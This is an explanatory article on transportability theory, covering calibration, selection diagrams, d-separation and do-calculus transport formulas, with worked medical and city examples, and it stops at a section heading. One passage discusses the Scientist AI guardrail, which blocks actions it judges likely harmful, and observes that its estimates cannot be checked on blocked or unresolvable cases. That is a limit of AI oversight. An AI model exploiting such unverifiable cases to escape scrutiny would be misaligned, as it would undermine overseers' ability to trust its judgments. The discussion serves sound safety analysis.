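# Transportability theory and selection diagrams: when calibration on resolvable questions carries over to unresolvable ones

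## What does it mean for a forecaster's track record to carry over to other questions?

Transportability theory is the part of causal inference that studies when a finding from one population justifies a conclusion about another. In the standard example, doctors want to know whether the result of a drug trial in another city holds for their own patients, who may be older or sicker than the people in the trial. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) gave the problem a general mathematical treatment in *External Validity*. Researchers have observed outcomes in one population, called the source, and want to draw a conclusion about another, called the target.

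A forecaster's track record is a finding of this sort too. Suppose a world model, an AI system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, has assigned 80% to thousands of statements whose truth later came out, and 80% of them were true. A user now asks whether a dead politician ever intended to keep a promise, or whether a bank failure caused a recession. The model again assigns 80%, but nobody will ever record the answer. The user would like to treat this 80% as odds of four to one, as with the earlier statements. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the record measured and on what the old questions have in common with the new one.

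### Calibration and the calibration curve

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match the frequency of the truth: of the statements it puts at 80%, 80% are true. Write F for the forecast and Y for the true answer, with Y=1 if the statement is true. The calibration curve is then P(Y=1 | F=p), the share of statements given probability p that are true, for each value of p. On a plot, perfect calibration is the 45-degree line. An invented record might look like this:

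| Stated probability | Statements | Of which true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 520 | 52% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 95% | 800 | 720 | 90% |

This forecaster is reliable at 20% and 80% and overconfident at the top, where one statement in ten fails instead of one in twenty.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot help anyone choose a dry day. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other models' output, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss, which also penalize uninformative forecasts. Medical statisticians distinguish calibration, the agreement between the stated risks and what happens, from discrimination, the ability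 to rank high-risk cases above low-risk ones.

The curve also depends on the mix of questions that went into it. For example, the 2,000 statements at 80% in the table could consist of 1,200 about elections, of which 90% were true, and 800 about company earnings, of which 65% were true. That makes 1,080 plus 520, or 1,600 true statements, which is 80% of the total. If the same forecaster then assigns 80% to 400 new election statements and 1,600 new earnings statements, and does as well on each topic as before, 1,400 of them, or 70%, will be true. The share of true statements falls only because the mix of topics changed.

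Calibration is therefore a property of a forecaster on a particular population of questions. A record carries over to a target population when P*(Y=1 | F=p) = P(Y=1 | F=p) at the values of p that matter to the user, where P* is the distribution in the target population. A single question has no calibration curve, so the user also has to decide which population it comes from, such as statements about politicians' intentions or statements about the causes of recessions.

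Medicine has the best evidence on how badly this equality can fail, because hospitals use risk scores for years and record deaths. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) collects such cases, including that of EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The score showed no systematic decline in discrimination, its ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, even though it came to overstate average risk by more than a factor of two.

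Calibration can vary as much between places as over time. Researchers tested a model for predicting in-hospital COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the 95% prediction interval ran from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. With a spread that wide, the average across sites is a poor guide to how well the model will be calibrated at a new one.

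These figures don't transfer directly to AI, because EuroSCORE is a fixed formula that cannot register improvements in surgery, whereas a world model with access to the news might. But the medical evidence does show that calibration can collapse while other measures of quality stay good. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* summarizes earlier machine learning work with a similar finding, that calibration commonly degrades when the data shift. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that performance on current forecasting benchmarks translates into forecasting ability that generalizes. Benchmark questions lean towards topics that competitive forecasters enjoy and towards questions that resolve within the testing window.

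### Resolvable and unresolvable questions

A question is resolvable if someone will record its true answer, so that forecasts can be scored against it, and unresolvable otherwise. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) has language models propose yes-or-no questions whose answers should shift beliefs about some larger question, such as whether the United States will enter a recession. A separate AI agent then searches news articles, decides whether each question can be resolved, and returns an answer and a date. People who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 92.6% of them. Whether investment in AI data centers will shrink within six months is a good question by this standard, but whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" is too vague to settle. Unresolvable questions score zero because models could otherwise gain by being vague.

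Better wording would make the question about the economy resolvable, but it would not help with a question about what a dead person intended, or about whether a recession would have happened without the bank failure, since we can't observe a history in which the bank survived. Such questions can still have true answers, but nobody can check an 80% forecast against them. Calibration doesn't apply to a sentence with no truth value, such as "red is the best color".

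Forecasting researchers have treated unresolvable questions as a separate problem. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market that pays each participant according to how well their prediction matches another participant's, without using an outcome. This method is much weaker as a check on calibration than as a way to set payments, because forecasters who share a mistake will agree.

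This question matters most for a proposal called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that answers questions, and both would represent their own uncertainty. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language outline by LawZero, the organization developing it, describes a system that takes a statement and returns a probability. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for example, it might return 0.05. Most of what people write would enter the training data only as a record that somebody wrote it. Whether the claim is true would remain a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer.

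Many of the statements that matter most for safety can't be scored. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) class the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, and note that some observable facts will never be observed. Their predictor is also meant to serve as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield a deadly toxin, and the system estimates a 30% chance that answering leads to harm and withholds the answer. Blocking the answer removes the event that would have tested the estimate. If calibration on checkable statements does not carry over to such cases, even a long and excellent public record offers little protection there. Bengio and colleagues rest their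 case for the system's accuracy partly on informal premises, which they say developers should test where possible.

### From threats to licensing assumptions

Long before anyone forecast with AI, scientists worried about whether results carry over to other settings, a problem usually called external validity. In 1963, Campbell and Stanley described it as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalizes to. The economist Charles Manski later defined it more narrowly, saying that an experiment has external validity if its treatment group has the same distribution of outcomes as a real program would produce.

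Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature after Campbell and Stanley consists mostly of "threats", explanations of what may go wrong when someone transfers a result. It contains hardly any "licensing assumptions", formal conditions that would justify the transfer if they held. They attribute this partly to how researchers are judged. A researcher who lists threats looks prudent, while one who writes down an assumption seems to endorse it and invites others to look for ways it could fail, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." They also give a technical reason, which is that anyone can describe a threat in plain English with an anecdote, but stating a licensing assumption requires a language in which the difference between two populations has an exact meaning.

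Van Calster and colleagues give reasons why a risk model may fail in a new hospital: the patients differ, the measurements differ, and both change over time. Paleka and colleagues do something similar for language models. Both lists are useful, but a user can't determine from either when to trust an 80% forecast. Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating the model locally and continuing to monitor it. This is sound advice for a hospital, but it doesn't help with an unresolvable question, because there are no local outcomes to collect. The only remaining option is to rely on assumptions about what resolvable and unresolvable questions share, and those assumptions should be explicit. Pearl and Bareinboim write them down in a selection diagram, a causal graph with marks on whatever may differ between source and target.

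### A causal model with three variables

Reading such a diagram takes a few tools, and a graph with three variables is enough to introduce them:

Z → X → Y

Let Z be whether a patient lives near a clinic, X whether the patient takes a drug, and Y whether the patient recovers. An arrow means that one variable directly affects the next. Behind the arrows stands a structural causal model, which consists of one equation per variable and a probability distribution for the background noise:

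```
living near the clinic:   z = f(u_Z)
taking the drug:          x = g(z, u_X)
recovering:               y = h(x, u_Y)
```

The u terms cover everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's own wish for the drug, and in this example they are independent of one another. Each equation, together with the distribution of its noise, is a mechanism, which Pearl and Bareinboim assume stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. Omitting a variable from an equation is also a claim about the world. Z does not appear in the equation for y, so living near the clinic affects recovery only through the drug.

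Some numbers help. Half the patients live near the clinic. Of those, 80% take the drug, against 20% of the patients who live far away. The drug's takers recover in 70% of cases, everyone else in 40%. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor per mechanism:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x)

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, call this the rule of product decomposition, and it holds for every causal graph without loops whose noise terms are independent. In the example, 55% of all patients recover. In a town where only 10% live near the clinic and everything else works as before, only the factor P(z) changes. Fewer people take the drug and overall recovery drops to about 48%, but the recovery rates stay at 70% with the drug and 40% without it. A doctor would therefore be right to carry over the 70% and 40% to the new town, but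 wrong to carry over the 55%.

The do-operator expresses an intervention. Writing do(X=1) means replacing the equation for X with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations alone, as if someone gave the drug to every patient. This differs from observing who takes the drug. Among patients who take it, 80% live near the clinic, because proximity is one reason people take it. Under do(X=1) the figure is 50%, because giving everyone the drug doesn't change where they live. The recovery rate is 70% in both cases, but only because nothing besides the drug's effect connects X with Y. If healthier people were both more likely to take the drug and more likely to recover without it, the recovery rate among those who chose it would be higher than the rate under do(X=1) and would overstate the drug's benefit.

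### d-separation and colliders

d-separation is a rule for finding out from the graph alone which variables are independent once others are held fixed. It works on paths, where a path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell compare paths to pipes and dependence to water: a single open pipe lets some through, and a single blockage closes a pipe. A path can pass through a variable in a chain (A → B → C), in a fork (A ← B → C), or at a collider (A → B ← C), where two arrowheads meet. A set S of variables blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

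- the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S;
- the path contains a collider that is outside S and has no descendant in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S whatever the equations are. Variables with an open path between them are nearly always dependent, although numerical coincidences can cancel the dependence.

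In the clinic graph, patients near the clinic recover more often than patients far away, 64% against 46%. Holding X fixed blocks the only path between distance and recovery, so distance should not help predict recovery among patients known to have taken the drug. In fact, 70% of them recover at either distance. This part of the graph is testable, because the graph would be wrong if nearby drug takers recovered more often than distant ones.

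Colliders are counterintuitive because holding one fixed creates a dependence where there was none. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain this with two fair coins, tossed independently, and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. Once the bell has rung, three of the four possible results remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them, so its probability of heads is 2/3. Learning that the second coin landed heads returns that probability to 1/2, while learning that it landed tails raises it to 1, because at least one coin must have landed heads. Neither coin affects the other, and the dependence comes entirely from looking only at cases where the bell rang.

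Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has the same effect, but weaker. Suppose the only evidence about the bell is a witness who always reports a real ring but also reports a ring half the time when the bell is silent. Given such a report, the first coin has a 4/7 chance of heads, and learning that the second coin landed heads lowers that chance to 1/2. This is why the second condition for blocking mentions descendants. The clinic graph also has a collider at X, where the arrow from Z meets the influence of the noise u_X. Among people who took the drug, those who live far away will tend to have wanted it badly.

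Track records can contain colliders too, because they include only resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. By 2025 the question had resolved to "no", but it could not have resolved to "yes" until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Whether the question has resolved therefore depends on both the deadline and the answer, which makes it a collider. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance to each of 100 such questions about different people, and 40 of those people will in fact reach the age in question, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But anyone who scores the forecaster before the first of those birthdays will find only "no" answers, so the forecaster will appear to have overestimated the chance of survival. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed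 by the time of scoring, and accept that this may leave fewer questions to test on.

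## How does a selection diagram show what two populations share?

A selection diagram is a causal graph with one extra kind of node, which marks where two populations may differ. In the clinic example, half the patients in the first town live near the clinic, against only 10% in the second. The selection diagram for the two towns is:

S → Z → X → Y

The new node S (unrelated to the set S in the definition of d-separation) points at Z, living near the clinic, because the towns differ in that variable. Drawing no arrow from S to X or Y amounts to claiming that people at a given distance from the clinic take the drug equally often in both towns, and that the drug works equally well in both.

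### The formal definition

Pearl and Bareinboim define the diagram for two structural causal models, M for the source and M* for the target, which share a causal graph G. The selection diagram contains:

- every arrow in G;
- an extra arrow S_i → V_i for every variable V_i whose equation might differ between the populations (f_i ≠ f_i*), or whose noise might have a different distribution (P(U_i) ≠ P*(U_i)).

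S points at survival if either the equation for survival or the distribution of its noise differs between the two hospitals. If surgeons in the target hospital use a different technique, the equation differs. If they use the same technique on patients who are frailer in ways that nobody recorded, the equation stays the same but the noise has a different distribution. The diagram doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

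Setting S to s* switches from the source population to the target, so P*(v | do(x)) = P(v | do(x), s*). Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variable selection for transportability* that S only indicates where the mechanisms might differ and is not a standard random variable. Drawing it as a node is still useful because d-separation then applies to it, and a quantity that is independent of S is the same in both populations. In the clinic diagram, X blocks the only path from S to Y, so the recovery rates of 70% and 40% carry over.

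The rule of product decomposition leads to the same result:

P*(z, x, y) = P*(z) P(x | z) P(y | x)

Only the factor for the variable with an S arrow gets an asterisk. To predict the 48% recovery rate in the second town, a doctor has to find out where its patients live but can take everything else from the first town. If S also pointed at Y, the last factor would be P*(y | x), and the doctor would have to record recoveries in the second town as well.

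### The missing arrows carry the assumptions

By definition, an arrow from S means only that a mechanism might differ between the two populations, so including one assumes very little. Leaving one out assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. This invariance assumption lets researchers apply results from one population to the other. Mehrotra and colleagues write that excluding arrows or selection nodes is a stronger assumption than including them. An unnecessary S arrow may force researchers to collect data they didn't need or give up on a transfer that would have worked, but wrongly omitting one can give them a false answer with no warning.

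The most cautious diagram has an S arrow at every variable. In the clinic example, all three factors would then have asterisks, and the first town's data would be useless for the second. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this case amounts to finding the answer from scratch in the target population. Researchers can be this cautious if they can collect outcomes there. If outcomes never become available, they can't reach an answer with this diagram.

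Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, describe how to build a selection diagram. The researcher first combines the causal graphs of the two populations into one that contains every variable and arrow from each. The researcher then adds the selection node, all causes of the outcome whose distributions differ between the populations, and every path between the selection node and the outcome that the order of events or expert knowledge doesn't rule out.

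Where the arrows from S belong depends on which variables are in the graph. Suppose age affects recovery, the two towns have different age distributions, and the researcher leaves age out. Age then becomes part of the noise in recovery, and S has to point at Y even though people of the same age recover equally often in both towns. With age in the graph, S points at age instead, and the towns share the mechanism for recovery. Adding a variable can turn a difference that blocks the transfer into one that researchers can measure and correct for.

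A hidden cause can also affect several variables at once. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, follow the usual convention of drawing a double-headed arrow between two variables whose equations share a noise term. If that term has a different distribution in the target, both mechanisms may differ, so both variables need an S arrow. An observed change can also affect several variables. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) deals with people whose outcomes depend on their neighbors in a network. Its diagram has a single selection node for a change in who is connected to whom, with arrows to a person's position in the network, the characteristics of the neighbors, and how much treatment the neighbors receive.

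### Los Angeles and New York

In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, somebody wants to apply the results of a randomized trial in Los Angeles to New York. The numbers here are invented. The trial finds that a treatment X raises an outcome Y by 10 points in group 1 and by 30 points in group 2. In Los Angeles, 70% of people belong to group 1 and 30% to group 2, so the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. Nobody has run a trial in New York, but a survey there shows that 40% of people belong to group 1 and 60% to group 2.

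Suppose first that the groups are ages, with younger people in group 1 and older people in group 2. Age affects the outcome, and outside the trial it also affects who seeks treatment. The cities differ in how old their residents are, so S points at age. It does not point at Y, which means that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. The effects of 10 and 30 points then hold in New York too, and only the weights change:

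P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The effect in New York is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points. An expression that combines findings from the source with observations from the target is called a transport formula. Pearl (2015), in *Generalizing Experimental Findings*, traces this one to eighteenth-century demographers, who used it to predict a population's overall mortality from death rates at each age.

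Now suppose that the groups are levels of language skill, with the more skilled people in group 2. Skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. It is related to the effect only because older people tend to have more of it, and neither study recorded age. The two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier in life, so S points at skill and nothing else. Say the treatment is worth 10 points to a younger person and 40 to an older one. Out of every 1,000 residents:

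| City and skill group | Younger | Older | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, group 1 | 700 | 0 | 10 points |
| Los Angeles, group 2 | 100 | 200 | 30 points |
| New York, group 1 | 400 | 0 | 10 points |
| New York, group 2 | 400 | 200 | 20 points |

Each city has 800 younger and 200 older residents, so the average effect is 16 points in both. The Los Angeles average therefore holds in New York without adjustment. Reweighting it by skill would give 22 points, which is too high, because it carries over the 30-point effect for group 2 from Los Angeles. In New York, that group contains many more young people, and the effect is only 20 points.

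Skill poses the collider problem again because age and S both have arrows pointing into it. Age and city are independent in the population as a whole, but among people with strong language skills, a New Yorker is more likely to be young. Adjusting for skill therefore introduces an age difference between the cities.

A third possibility is that skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, but New York has a larger share of older people. S then points at age, which nobody measured. In Los Angeles, all of the older residents and one in eight of the younger ones belong to group 2. For 60% of New Yorkers to belong to group 2, about 543 out of every 1,000 must be older, which makes the average effect there about 26 points. Reweighting by skill would still give 22, which is too low because skill is an imperfect substitute for age.

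### Why the data cannot choose the diagram

In the second and third cases the researchers have the same information: the trial results by skill group in Los Angeles, and the share of each group in both cities. But the right answer is 16 points in one case and 26 in the other. Outcomes among New Yorkers who chose the treatment for themselves wouldn't necessarily show which answer is right, because Pearl and Bareinboim allow for hidden factors that affect both who takes the treatment and how well they do.

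The same problem arises with the graphs for age and language skill. Any distribution of X, Y and Z compatible with the language-skill graph is also compatible with the age graph, yet the two graphs require different formulas. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) first proposed selection diagrams in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, which also presents two diagrams that are statistically indistinguishable even though the effect is transportable in only one of them. They conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion". To know whether and how a result carries over, researchers have to know which mechanism produced the difference between the populations, as well as the size of the difference in the data.

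That knowledge has to come from somewhere else. Pearl discusses two cities whose residents differ in reading ability. No adjustment is needed if the gap comes from their educational programs, since education in itself doesn't change how people respond to the treatment, but adjustment is needed if the gap comes from age. The reading scores alone aren't enough to choose between the two diagrams, though someone who knows the history of the schools in both cities could make a good case for one of them. The same ambiguity affects variables that lie between treatment and outcome, such as a biological marker of disease. The marker's level among treated patients may change because the treatment works differently or because different people take it.

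Data can still help. A census of ages would distinguish the second case from the third, and researchers can usually test some of a diagram's consequences. But a census helps only if someone already suspects that age matters, and the belief that people of the same age respond alike in both cities is a further causal assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph of either population, but they consider that knowledge necessary for any justified transfer, with or without a diagram.

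### What the definition leaves out

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions of the standard setting: the source and target have the same variables and the same graph, interventions mean the same thing in both, and the researcher knows which mechanisms may differ. Each of these assumptions can fail. For example, if a cause operates only in the target, a graph drawn from the source alone will not contain it.

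A selection diagram can represent small differences between the two populations' graphs. The 2011 paper covers the case where X affects Y in the source but not in the target. The diagram is then X → Y ← S, and setting S to its target value switches off the arrow from X. The later paper is more restrictive, reserving a more elaborate notation for cases where the source graph has extra arrows. It also excludes cases where cause and effect are reversed between the populations. Suppose one shop's prices affect its sales, while another shop adjusts its prices in response to sales. A graph covering both shops would need arrows in both directions, which would form a loop, and the theory works only for graphs without loops.

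The definition is also limited to differences between the populations themselves. It excludes sampling selection bias, in which two samples from a single population differ because researchers chose them by different criteria. In diagrams for that problem, the arrows point towards S because a person's characteristics affect whether they get into the study.

The most serious limitation of an S arrow is that it records only whether a mechanism may differ between the populations, not by how much. The arrow looks the same whether a drug's success rate is one percentage point lower in the target population or the drug is lethal there. Felekis and colleagues therefore propose adding limits on how far each mechanism may shift. This yields a range for the target effect, whereas the classical theory gives either an exact formula or nothing.

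Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, use an example from Huitfeldt to show how much a bare S arrow can leave out. In a randomized trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles, 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of the people assigned not to play. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. Because the baseline death rates differ, S must point at death, and a diagram with only the game and death in it doesn't justify any prediction of New York's death rate if everyone there had to play.

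Of the 99% in Los Angeles who would otherwise have survived, the game killed one in six, as expected with a six-chamber revolver. In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%, for a total mortality of 20.8%. Adding the trial's difference of 16.5 points to the New York baseline would instead give 21.5%, and multiplying the baseline by the trial's risk ratio of 17.5 would give 87.5%.

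Cinelli and Pearl get to 20.8% by splitting the causes of death into poor health and bad luck in the game. S points only at health, so the diagram now assumes that revolvers in the two cities have the same number of chambers. It also assumes that health and luck are independent. The calculation also relies on the fact that a person dies if either cause occurs. No arrow can express this fact, because it concerns the form of the equation for death.

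According to Cinelli's summary of the dispute on the forum LessWrong, Huitfeldt and his co-authors took examples like this as a sign that selection diagrams may not help much when effects vary between populations. Cinelli replies that the diagrams correctly rule out the transfer until someone supplies the extra knowledge, and that they can then incorporate it. The example supports both views, because the diagram prevents a careless extrapolation but the prediction depends on knowing how a revolver works.

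For the same reason, a diagram may require more measurements than a particular question needs. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a Finnish trial of a program to prevent cognitive decline, whose results researchers want to apply in the United States. High blood pressure and a gene variant both affect the risk of decline, and both differ in frequency between the two populations, so according to the diagram, researchers must adjust for both. But in their made-up equations, whatever people's genes, the program lowers the risk by 40 percentage points in those with high blood pressure and by 0.1 points in everyone else. Adjusting for blood pressure alone is then enough to transport the risk difference, but not the risk ratio or the average risk in each group. Researchers could know this only from the form of the equation.

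### The potential-outcomes version

Many statisticians and epidemiologists approach the same problem without graphs. They work with potential outcomes: Y_x is the outcome a person would have under treatment x, whether or not he or she receives it. Their central assumption is conditional exchangeability between the populations:

Y_x ⊥ S | Z for every treatment x

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same characteristics Z, the outcomes under each treatment have the same distribution in the source and the target. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that researchers must therefore measure everything that both modifies the treatment's effect and differs between the populations. For the average effect alone, a weaker condition is enough: among people with the same Z, the average difference between treatment and no treatment is the same in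 both populations.

In the Los Angeles and New York example, exchangeability holds given age when the groups are defined by age. When the groups are defined by language skill and the two cities have the same age distribution, exchangeability holds without any adjustment but fails given skill. Pearl argues that researchers can't make these judgments by intuition alone, and that even simple examples are formidable without a graph. In a commentary on generalizability, Pearl and Bareinboim (2019) add that researchers in the potential-outcomes tradition start by assuming exchangeability, while a diagram lets them work out whether it follows from more basic assumptions about mechanisms. A diagram can also show that a transfer is valid even though exchangeability fails.

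Huitfeldt and colleagues knew of no published formal framework other than selection diagrams for choosing which variables to adjust for under assumptions of this type. However, they consider the assumptions implausible in most medical studies, because researchers must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, and the target population differs in unmeasured causes of heart disease. Exchangeability fails, so a researcher who relies on it can't predict that homeopathy will be useless there too. A researcher who assumes that the treatment's relative effect is stable could make that prediction. The criticism applies equally to selection diagrams, which would have an S arrow pointing to heart disease.

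When all the variables in Z precede the treatment, the two approaches lead to very similar analyses, but they differ when the treatment affects some of those variables. In Pearl's example, schooling and job training both raise a person's skill, skill alone determines salary, and the populations differ in training. Among people assigned a given amount of schooling who then reach a given skill, salary doesn't depend on training, so the finding can be transferred using a diagram. Exchangeability concerns what people who now have that skill would earn with a different amount of schooling. Their skill, and therefore their salary, would then have depended on their training, so exchangeability fails. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that diagrams have this advantage in principle, but they knew of no published study that made a convincing case for a transfer that needed it.

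## How does the theory decide whether a finding transports?

A finding transports if the selection diagram and the available data together leave only one possible answer for the target population. Pearl and Bareinboim define this for the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y, when researchers have three kinds of data:

- P, what they observed in the source without intervening;
- I, the results of their experiments in the source;
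- P*, what they observed in the target, where they can't run experiments.

The effect P*(y | do(x)) is transportable if it is uniquely computable from P, I and P* in every model that fits the diagram. A diagram specifies which variables affect which and which mechanisms the populations share, but not the equations, so infinitely many pairs of source and target models fit it. If two of these pairs give the same P, I and P* but different effects in the target, the effect is not transportable, however large the sample.

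Transportability extends identifiability, an older concept defined for a single population. A causal effect is identifiable if the causal graph and observational data determine it without an experiment. Transportability adds a second population, where experiments may provide information that observations of the target population can't.

### Trivial and direct transport

Sometimes the target data alone are enough, which Pearl and Bareinboim call trivial transportability. In the diagram X → Y ← S, for example, a drug may work differently in the target hospital, but no hidden factor influences both who takes it and who recovers. Then P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x), so the recovery rate among the target's own drug takers gives the answer without the source trial. This only works if someone records recoveries in the target.

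A finding is directly transportable if it is the same in both populations and needs no adjustment, like the recovery rates of 70% and 40% in the clinic example. Direct transport also covers the case where S points only at the treatment, because patients in one town are keener on the drug. A randomized trial assigns the drug by lottery, so this difference doesn't affect its result. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that Manski's definition of external validity is equivalent to direct transport, so it doesn't allow for using target data to correct a result.

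Many problems fall between these two cases, with part of the answer coming from the source and part from the target. Researchers then need a transport formula to combine them.

### Three rules for rewriting

Setting S to s* selects the target population, so the effect researchers want is P(y | do(x), s*). They can't estimate it directly because nobody has run the experiment in the target. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) explain how to rewrite the expression until no term contains both s* and a do-operator. Researchers can then use data from the source to estimate any term without s*, and observations of the target to estimate any term without a do-operator.

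The rewriting uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl introduced in 1995. Each one applies if a d-separation holds in the graph after certain arrows have gone:

1. **Drop an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y is independent of Z given X and W once the arrows into X are deleted.
2. **Exchange an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y is independent of Z given X and W once the arrows into X and out of Z are deleted.
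3. **Drop an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y is independent of Z given X and W once the arrows into X are deleted, along with the arrows into every Z variable that has no effect, direct or indirect, on W.

Deleting the arrows into X imitates a randomized trial, in which random assignment replaces the usual causes of treatment. In the second rule, deleting the arrows out of Z removes Z's effects, so any remaining association between Z and Y must come from elsewhere, such as a common cause. If none remains, observing a value of Z and setting Z to that value lead to the same prediction about Y.

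### S-admissible sets and the reweighting formula

A set of variables Z is S-admissible if the outcome Y is independent of S given Z and X in the diagram with the arrows into X deleted. This means that once we know a person's treatment and their values of Z, also knowing which population they belong to doesn't help us predict their outcome. Age has this property in the first version of the Los Angeles and New York example.

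Suppose Z is S-admissible and consists of characteristics that people have before treatment. The formula for reweighting by age then takes five steps:

```
P*(y | do(x))
(1)  = P(y | do(x), s*)
(2)  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)
(3)  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)
(4)  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)
(5)  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)
```

1. This is the definition of S, which selects the target when it equals s*.
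2. The law of total probability splits the population into groups by Z.
3. Rule 1 drops s* from the first factor, because Z is S-admissible.
4. Rule 3 drops do(x) from the second factor, because a treatment can't change what came before it.
5. The definition of S turns P(z | s*) back into P*(z).

The third step depends on the invariance assumption. This step replaces the first factor, an experimental result from the target that nobody has, with the corresponding experimental result from the source. If S also pointed at Y, Rule 1 wouldn't apply and the derivation would stop there.

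The empty set can also be S-admissible, in which case the effect transports directly. Adding a variable to an admissible set can make it inadmissible, as language skill did when it was a collider between age and city. Adjusting for every measured variable can therefore introduce error.

The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source. If New York has residents over 90 and the Los Angeles trial enrolled none, the trial gives no value of P(y | do(x), z) to reweight for that group, even though the independence still holds in the diagram.

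### When the treatment changes the intermediate variable

Step 4 fails if the treatment affects Z. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with a surrogate endpoint, which doctors measure in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. Suppose a long trial of a drug shows that cholesterol is a good guide to later heart disease. Manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol, which changes the drug's effect on cholesterol. Doctors want to know how much heart disease to expect under the drug now, without waiting for another long trial.

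The source here is the population at the time of the trial and the target is the same place some years later. The drug X affects heart disease Y both through cholesterol Z and in other ways, and hidden factors influence both who takes the drug and who gets the disease. S points only at cholesterol. The derivation is:

```
P*(y | do(x))
(1)  = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))
(2)  = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)
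(3)  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)
```

The first line is again the law of total probability. The second uses Rule 2, which assumes that no hidden factor affects both taking the drug and cholesterol. The third uses Rule 1, which applies because cholesterol is S-admissible. The weights are now P*(z | x), the distribution of cholesterol levels among people who take the drug in the new population.

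Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people who received the drug in the trial ended up with low cholesterol. Of these, 5% developed heart disease, compared with 20% of those whose cholesterol stayed high, so the overall rate among people who received the drug was 11%. Years later, 90% of the people who take the drug have low cholesterol, so the formula predicts a rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If a third of the population takes the drug, and 30% of everyone else has low cholesterol, then half the population has low cholesterol. Someone who used this population-wide distribution, P*(z), as the weights would predict 12.5%, almost twice the right answer.

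Doctors get the 6.5% figure without recording heart disease in the new population. They only have to observe who takes the drug and measure cholesterol. If they suspect that a hidden factor, such as an interest in healthy living, affects both drug use and cholesterol, they can't assume that P*(z | x) equals P*(z | do(x)). They could still run a short trial in the new population that measures only cholesterol, and use its results as the weights.

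Longer causal chains call for repeated use of the same steps. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the treatment influences Z only by way of a further variable W, and the populations differ in how Z responds to W. The formula becomes:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

The first two factors come from the trial, and the last comes from observing the target. Researchers can use a formula like this before collecting data to see which measurements each study does and doesn't need.

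### Proving that no formula exists

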